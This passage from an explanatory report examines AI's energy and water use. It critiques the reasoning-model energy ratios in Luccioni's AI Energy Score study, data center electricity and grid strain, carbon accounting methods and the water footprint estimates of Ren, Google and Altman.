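| Hunyuan-1.8B (Tencent) | 1.8 billion | 0.004 Wh | 1.5 Wh | 350 |
| SmolLM3-3B (Hugging Face) | 3 billion | 0.018 Wh | 12.8 Wh | 700 |
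| Gemma 3 4B (Google) | 4 billion | 0.034 Wh | 11.8 Wh | 340 |
| Phi 4 reasoning plus (Microsoft) | 14 billion | 0.018 Wh | 9.5 Wh | 510 |
| Slimmed-down R1 (DeepSeek) | 70 billion | 0.050 Wh | 7.6 Wh | 150 |
| Largest gpt-oss (OpenAI) | 120 billion | 5.3 Wh (low effort) | 8.5 Wh (high effort) | 1.6 |

The average of 30 doesn't describe any of these models. It is probably the average energy used with reasoning divided by the average used without it, which gives the most weight to the models that use the most energy. It can't be a plain average of the ratios, because these seven models alone would bring the average for 40 models above 50.

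Another major reason for the high ratios is that the runs without reasoning used surprisingly little energy. DeepSeek's model used only 0.05 Wh per query, about a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for a 500-token ChatGPT answer, even though it inefficiently handled queries one at a time. Microsoft's model used 66 joules per query, about as much as one H100 chip uses in a tenth of a second at full power. Those answers must have been very short. A settings file on Hugging Face from an early run of the benchmark fixes each text answer at exactly ten tokens, the same length as in "Power Hungry Processing". Gemma's result also suggests that the answers were short. Google released Gemma 3 without a reasoning mode, so its 340-fold increase probably comes from a longer limit on the answer.

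If the December runs without reasoning did stop at ten tokens, the study compared a full chain of reasoning with a fragment of a sentence. An ordinary answer of 300 tokens would use up to 30 times as much energy as that fragment. At that upper limit, the ratio of energy used with reasoning to energy used without it would fall from 150 to about 5 for DeepSeek's model, and from 510 to about 17 for Microsoft's. The study's ratio for OpenAI's model is much lower because that model was reasoning at both settings.

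The energy figures with reasoning switched on are more useful than the ratios, though neither describes a commercial service. The AI Energy Score counts only the graphics chips' energy, which makes its figures too low, and runs one query at a time, which makes them too high. Luccioni wrote in a Hugging Face post on the gpt-oss models that more detailed work was under way on how batching and answer length affect energy efficiency. A group led by Mosharaf Chowdhury offers an alternative in the University of Michigan's *AI energy use* (2026), with free measuring software and a public leaderboard. According to Bahi, their benchmark runs open models under conditions closer to those of a real service.

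Multiplying Altman's 0.34 Wh by 30 doesn't establish that a ChatGPT answer with reasoning uses 10 Wh. The study didn't include the models behind ChatGPT, and its average depends on which 40 models it included. It also doesn't show how many ChatGPT queries involve reasoning, or for how long.

### Reasoning answers and agents in 2026

Bahi estimated in 2026 that a reasoning answer uses 4.7 Wh, about 14 times as much as a short chat answer, with a wide range of 1.1 to 34 Wh. That is of the same order as the 5 to 13 Wh that most of the models in the table used with reasoning, but the agreement means little because the two sets of figures cover different things. Bahi's estimate rests mostly on Jegham's modeled figures, which are for commercial services and include the data center's overhead, while Luccioni's figures are for open models on otherwise idle chips.

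Agents matter more for total energy use. Bahi's example day of twenty short answers, three reasoning answers, one long document, two images and one agent task uses 176 Wh, and the agent task accounts for 150 Wh of that, or 85%. For a programmer who uses coding agents all day, Bahi gives a figure of 2,150 Wh.

These estimates are uncertain, ranging from 60 to 290 Wh for an agent task, mainly because no company has published how much energy rereading takes. The analyst Simon Couch, one of Bahi's sources, assumes 1,950 Wh per million tokens written, 390 Wh per million new tokens read, and 39 Wh per million tokens reread from a stored copy. An agent that goes back over 100,000 tokens of notes twenty times rereads two million tokens, which takes 78 Wh at Couch's rate. Zeke Hausfather, the other analyst, considers a range of 1 to 25% of the energy for reading new text, which would be 8 to 195 Wh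 for the same notes using Couch's figure for new text.

### Should companies choose the smallest model?

"Choosing the right model for the right task is important," Luccioni told Bloomberg about the December study. She advises companies to use the smallest or simplest model that does the job. For narrow tasks, her data strongly support this. On the AI Energy Score leaderboard, the best text classifiers use 0.22 Wh per 1,000 queries, while the largest multi-purpose model uses 27.8 Wh, about 126 times as much.

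A reasoning model's size is a poor guide to its energy use. Hugging Face's own SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, used 12.8 Wh per query, more than DeepSeek's model with 70 billion. The leaderboard gives SmolLM3 five stars with reasoning off and one star with it on. Switching off reasoning when a task doesn't need it, or limiting its length, may save more energy than choosing a smaller model.

The AI Energy Score doesn't measure the quality of answers, so it can't identify the smallest model that does the job. Its website advises users to look at accuracy separately. Having employees correct bad answers can easily cost a company more than it saves on electricity. Alibaba's smallest model uses 8.9 Wh less per reasoning query than Microsoft's. At 16.8 cents per kWh, the American household price in Bahi's calculator, that saves 0.15 cents per query, or 8,900 kWh and about $1,500 over a million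 queries.

Where the small model runs also matters. BLOOM used most of its energy while waiting for queries, and a company that moves from a busy commercial service to its own rarely used server could waste energy the same way. Her advice works best for large volumes of simple, repetitive work, where a company can check the accuracy once and keep the server in use. It is much less certain for open-ended questions and agents, where a capable model may finish in fewer steps than a small one.

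## Data centers, power grids and water

Luccioni cannot measure commercial data centers, their cooling systems or the grids that supply them, so she mostly relies on other people's figures for these subjects.

### What Luccioni has said about data centers

Some figures and phrases in media coverage of Luccioni come from hosts, introductions and blurbs rather than from her. In NPR's *How is the tech industry thinking about AI's environmental impact?* (2025), the host says that data centers could use as much as 12% of US electricity by 2028, that AI is leading a surge in water use, and that the Stargate project's 20 data centers would draw 15 gigawatts. Luccioni talks about small models and companies' "blanket ban on any kind of transparency". The podcast introduction to her interview with The Creative Process says that data centers use up to 1.5% of the world's electricity. NPR (2024) wrote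 of AI's "high emissions" in its description of her TED Radio Hour segment, and the line about data centers "wrecking the planet" comes from the blurb for her talk *We're doing AI all wrong. Here's how to get it right*.

Luccioni told Masters of Scale in June 2025 that data centers need "millions of liters of water", but added that there are no figures for individual sites. She said Microsoft's numbers for its cloud service are comparable to a small town's use. One figure in the interview comes from her own research. Training BLOOM emitted about 25 tons of carbon dioxide, and she and her colleagues found that the total roughly doubled when they included overhead such as cooling, storage and data transfer.

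She also suggested building a hundred small data centers instead of one huge one. Her example was a site under a university campus in Montreal that runs on hydroelectric power and reuses its waste heat. Smaller sites would spread the load over more of the grid and be closer to people who need the heat. However, the Montreal site's electricity is clean because it comes from Quebec's rivers, not because the site is small.

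Her fullest treatment of the subject is *Power, Heat, and Intelligence*, a Hugging Face explainer that she and Gamazaychikov published on November 5, 2025. It has 36 references and no new measurements. It notes that training needs large clusters of chips in one place, which is an obstacle to her idea of a hundred small sites.

### How much electricity data centers use

The explainer concludes that AI's environmental impacts are rising as quickly as AI itself. Figures from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, suggest that these impacts are rising fast, but more slowly than AI use. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the world's data centers used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. Electricity use at AI-focused data centers rose by 50%, while major AI providers reported three times as many active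 users.

The IEA projected in the same analysis that data centers would use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. Its November 2026 *World Energy Outlook* put the 2030 figure at 1,000 TWh under governments' stated policies. Luccioni is one of 30 outside reviewers listed in Spencer and Singh's *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, the IEA's full report, so these figures aren't a wholly independent check on her claims. The list also includes staff of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia.

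Chatbot answers account for very little of the total. ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion queries a day in mid-2025. At Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh each, that comes to

2.5 billion × 0.34 Wh × 365 days = 0.31 TWh a year,

or 0.06% of what data centers used. The IEA reaches a similar conclusion from another direction: if a simple AI text query replaced every conventional internet search, the queries would use less than 4 TWh a year.

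The calculation excludes training, other companies' models and data centers' non-AI work. It also counts every query as a short text answer. If 1% of those queries were coding-agent tasks at Bahi's 150 Wh each, they would add 1.4 TWh, more than four times as much as all the text answers. The IEA also says that video, reasoning and agent tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than simple text.

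### How data centers strain a local grid

Spread evenly over the year, 0.31 TWh is a constant draw of about 35 megawatts. That is less than two typical large data centers use, according to a Harvard study published in *Nature Sustainability* in November 2026. Dominici (2026), in *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI*, describes how her group located 403 "hyperscale" sites, the largest class of data center, and checked each against satellite images. Together the sites used 68 to 99 TWh between May 2024 and April 2025, an average of 19 to 28 megawatts each. The range is wide because the researchers couldn't observe how hard each site was running.

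A grid has to match supply to demand at every moment, and its power lines and transformers can carry only so much to any one place. A data center's share of the local supply matters more to its neighbors than its share of world electricity. Virginia has 142 of the 403 sites, and those 142 use about 21 TWh a year, equivalent to a steady 2,400 megawatts, or as much as two million average American households use.

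The explainer says Virginia has almost 35% of the world's hyperscale data centers and attributes this to cheap electricity, fast fiber connections, tax incentives and the early growth of the internet there. Harvard's count gives the same percentage, but of the US total. The explainer also says that only about half of the world's data centers are in the US, so Virginia's worldwide share is probably much lower. It says a cluster of data centers can require 5 or even 10 gigawatts, but this refers to a company's plans for an 11-gigawatt campus in Texas, not to one in operation.

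The strain is worse because developers can build a data center faster than utilities can build power plants and lines, so projects have to wait for a connection. The explainer says this can take up to five years even in France, which has surplus nuclear power. Utilities also struggle to plan, because some proposed projects never go ahead and some developers request a larger connection than they need at first. If a utility builds for every request, other customers may end up paying for equipment that nobody uses.

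Luccioni and Gamazaychikov say it is an exaggeration that AI data centers run at nearly full power all year. They put typical use at about 80% of capacity for training and 40 to 60% for inference, with large fluctuations. The IEA reports that server loads repeatedly swing by more than half of their rated capacity within a second. Luccioni and Gamazaychikov conclude in their explainer that gas suits such loads better than wind, solar or nuclear power, because batteries add significant costs. The IEA is more optimistic about batteries and expects data centers to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of them by 2030, which could also help the surrounding grid.

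For now, some American developers plan to generate power on site with gas because of the queues for grid connections. Satellite images show that about a fifth of these projects have begun clearing land or building. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power for data centers by 2030, mostly in the US. It doubts that on-site generation is always faster than waiting for a connection, because gas turbines are scarce and a reliable on-site supply needs 30 to 70% more capacity than the data center's demand.

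Luccioni also says in the explainer, citing Bloomberg, that data centers are raising household electricity bills. The IEA agrees that they can raise bills where supply is tight, because new demand requires new investment. Where there is spare capacity, a large, steady customer can lower prices by sharing the fixed costs of plants and lines. Her claim is therefore reasonable for some regions but not as a general rule.

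### Carbon emissions and purchased certificates

The explainer's figure for US emissions, 105 million tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, is out of date. It comes from Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, a preprint by members of the same Harvard group. The 2026 study has a much lower total, partly because it covers far fewer sites:

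| | 2024 preprint | Study published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers | 2,132, of all sizes | 403, hyperscale only |
| Electricity in a year | 193 TWh | 68–99 TWh |
| Share of US electricity | over 4% | 1.8% |
| Emissions | 105.6 million tons | 25.7 million tons |
| Share from fossil fuels | 56% | 54% |
| Emissions per kWh | 548 g | about 310 g (total divided by electricity) |

The last row is surprising because the fuel mix hardly changed. Coal plants emit roughly 1,000 grams per kWh and gas plants about 400. The preprint's mix, with 16% coal and about 40% other fossil fuel, should therefore give about 320 grams per kWh, not 548. At the newer study's rate, all 2,132 data centers would have emitted about 60 million tons in total.

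The preprint's most striking finding was that about 95% of data centers were in areas with dirtier electricity than the national average, but Dominici now reports that only about a quarter of the demand is in such areas. Luccioni and Gamazaychikov couldn't have known this in 2025, but the figure of 105 million tons they cited is now out of date.

Some coverage of the new study was also careless. PBS News' *Study reveals energy demands and emissions of America's data centers* (2026) states that data centers accounted for nearly 2% of total US energy consumption. The figure is a share of electricity, which is only part of the energy a country uses, and it excludes all smaller data centers. It also includes more than AI, since hyperscale sites host ordinary cloud computing too.

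The two Harvard studies and the explainer all use location-based accounting, which assigns emissions according to the power plants on each site's regional grid. Technology companies often report market-based figures instead, which account for the renewable energy they have contracted to buy. Suppose a data center uses 100 million kWh on a grid that emits 500 grams per kWh. Its location-based emissions are 50,000 tons. If the operator buys certificates for 100 million kWh of wind power generated elsewhere, its market-based emissions can be zero, even though the same plants still supply the building.

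In a comment below the explainer, one of its two authors (signed only "Article author") writes that location-based accounting should be "the focus when trying to quantify actual, physical emissions", but accepts that market-based accounting can encourage useful investment in renewables. This distinction is sensible because a certificate may help pay for a wind farm, but it doesn't show how much a data center adds to emissions from its local grid. Dominici found that emissions per kWh were more than twice as high in Wyoming as in Oregon.

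Location-based figures also have weaknesses. They use a region's average electricity mix, but the plant that increases its output for a new data center may well burn gas. A company also gets no credit for a wind farm that wouldn't exist without its money. The regional average excludes turbines on the data center's own site, so operators have to count those separately.

### How much water AI uses

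A data center's direct water use is the water that evaporates to cool it. Indirect use is the water consumed in generating its electricity, much of it to cool power plants. Cooling without evaporation saves water on site but usually takes more electricity, so reducing direct use often increases indirect use.

The explainer also includes the water used to make chips. Luccioni told Masters of Scale that during a drought in Taiwan, the government chose chip factories over farmers, who then couldn't plant their crops. The explainer cites a *New York Times* report that officials shut off irrigation to tens of thousands of acres. Those factories made chips for all kinds of devices, so the example is more about the chip industry in general than about AI.

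Two of the explainer's water figures are inconsistent. It says that the world's data centers consume 560 billion liters a year and that a hyperscale site uses "on average, up to 20 million liters" a day. If 20 million were the average, 77 such sites would use the entire global total, and the US alone has 403. The figure must be a maximum for the very largest sites. The explainer also cites the Harvard preprint for the 560 billion liters. This is probably a mistake in the references, since the preprint is a study of American electricity and carbon emissions.

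The best-known estimates of AI's water use come from Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside. In The Markup's *The Secret Water Footprint of AI Technology* (2023), he said that training GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, could directly consume 700,000 liters. A data center that uses 20 million liters a day uses that much in under an hour. Ren also estimated that ChatGPT needs a half-liter bottle of water for 20 to 50 questions and answers, or 10 to 25 milliliters each. In 2024, the *Washington Post* and Ren's group published an estimate of a whole bottle for one 100-word email. That estimate was based on 140 Wh of electricity per email, about 400 times Altman's figure for a query.

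Altman's blog post of June 2025 gave a far lower number, about 0.3 milliliters per query. Two months later, Google reported 0.26 milliliters, or five drops, for its median text query. Ren objected that Google had left out indirect water use, yet compared its result with his older estimates, which included it. Altman didn't explain what his figure covers, but each company's water and energy figures work out to about one liter per kWh, which suggests that he too counted only cooling.

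Ren's group has used a U.S. average of about 3.1 liters of indirect water use per kWh. Adding that brings Google's figure to about 1 milliliter per query and Altman's to 1.4. The objection is correct, since the companies' figures omit roughly three quarters of the water. But even the full amounts are at most a seventh of Ren's 2023 estimate, and a half-liter bottle would cover about 350 to 500 queries.

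Masley is relaxed about AI's national water use, as he is about the energy of personal ChatGPT use. He estimates that all American data centers accounted for about 0.2% of the country's freshwater consumption in 2023, including the water used to generate their electricity. The water they used on site accounted for 0.04%. AI was responsible for only part of the data centers' water use.

Masley also found a serious error in *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. Hao wrote that a data center Google planned near Santiago, Chile, could use a thousand times as much water as the local population. The comparison relied on a figure for the town's consumption that was read as liters but was actually in cubic meters, each of which is 1,000 liters. Hao has acknowledged the mistake. With the correct units, the data center could have used about as much water as the whole town,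 which is still a great deal for one building.

The main reply to Masley's national percentages is that water is expensive to move long distances, so a surplus in Michigan doesn't help a dry county in Arizona. Luccioni made this point on Masters of Scale when she named Arizona and Texas as places without "a lot of water to begin with". Masley answers that there is no good evidence that a data center's normal operation has left a community short of water. Settling the question for a given town requires knowing how much water the data center uses and the state of the local supply, but NPR reported in May 2025 that no American law required technology companies to disclose their water use.
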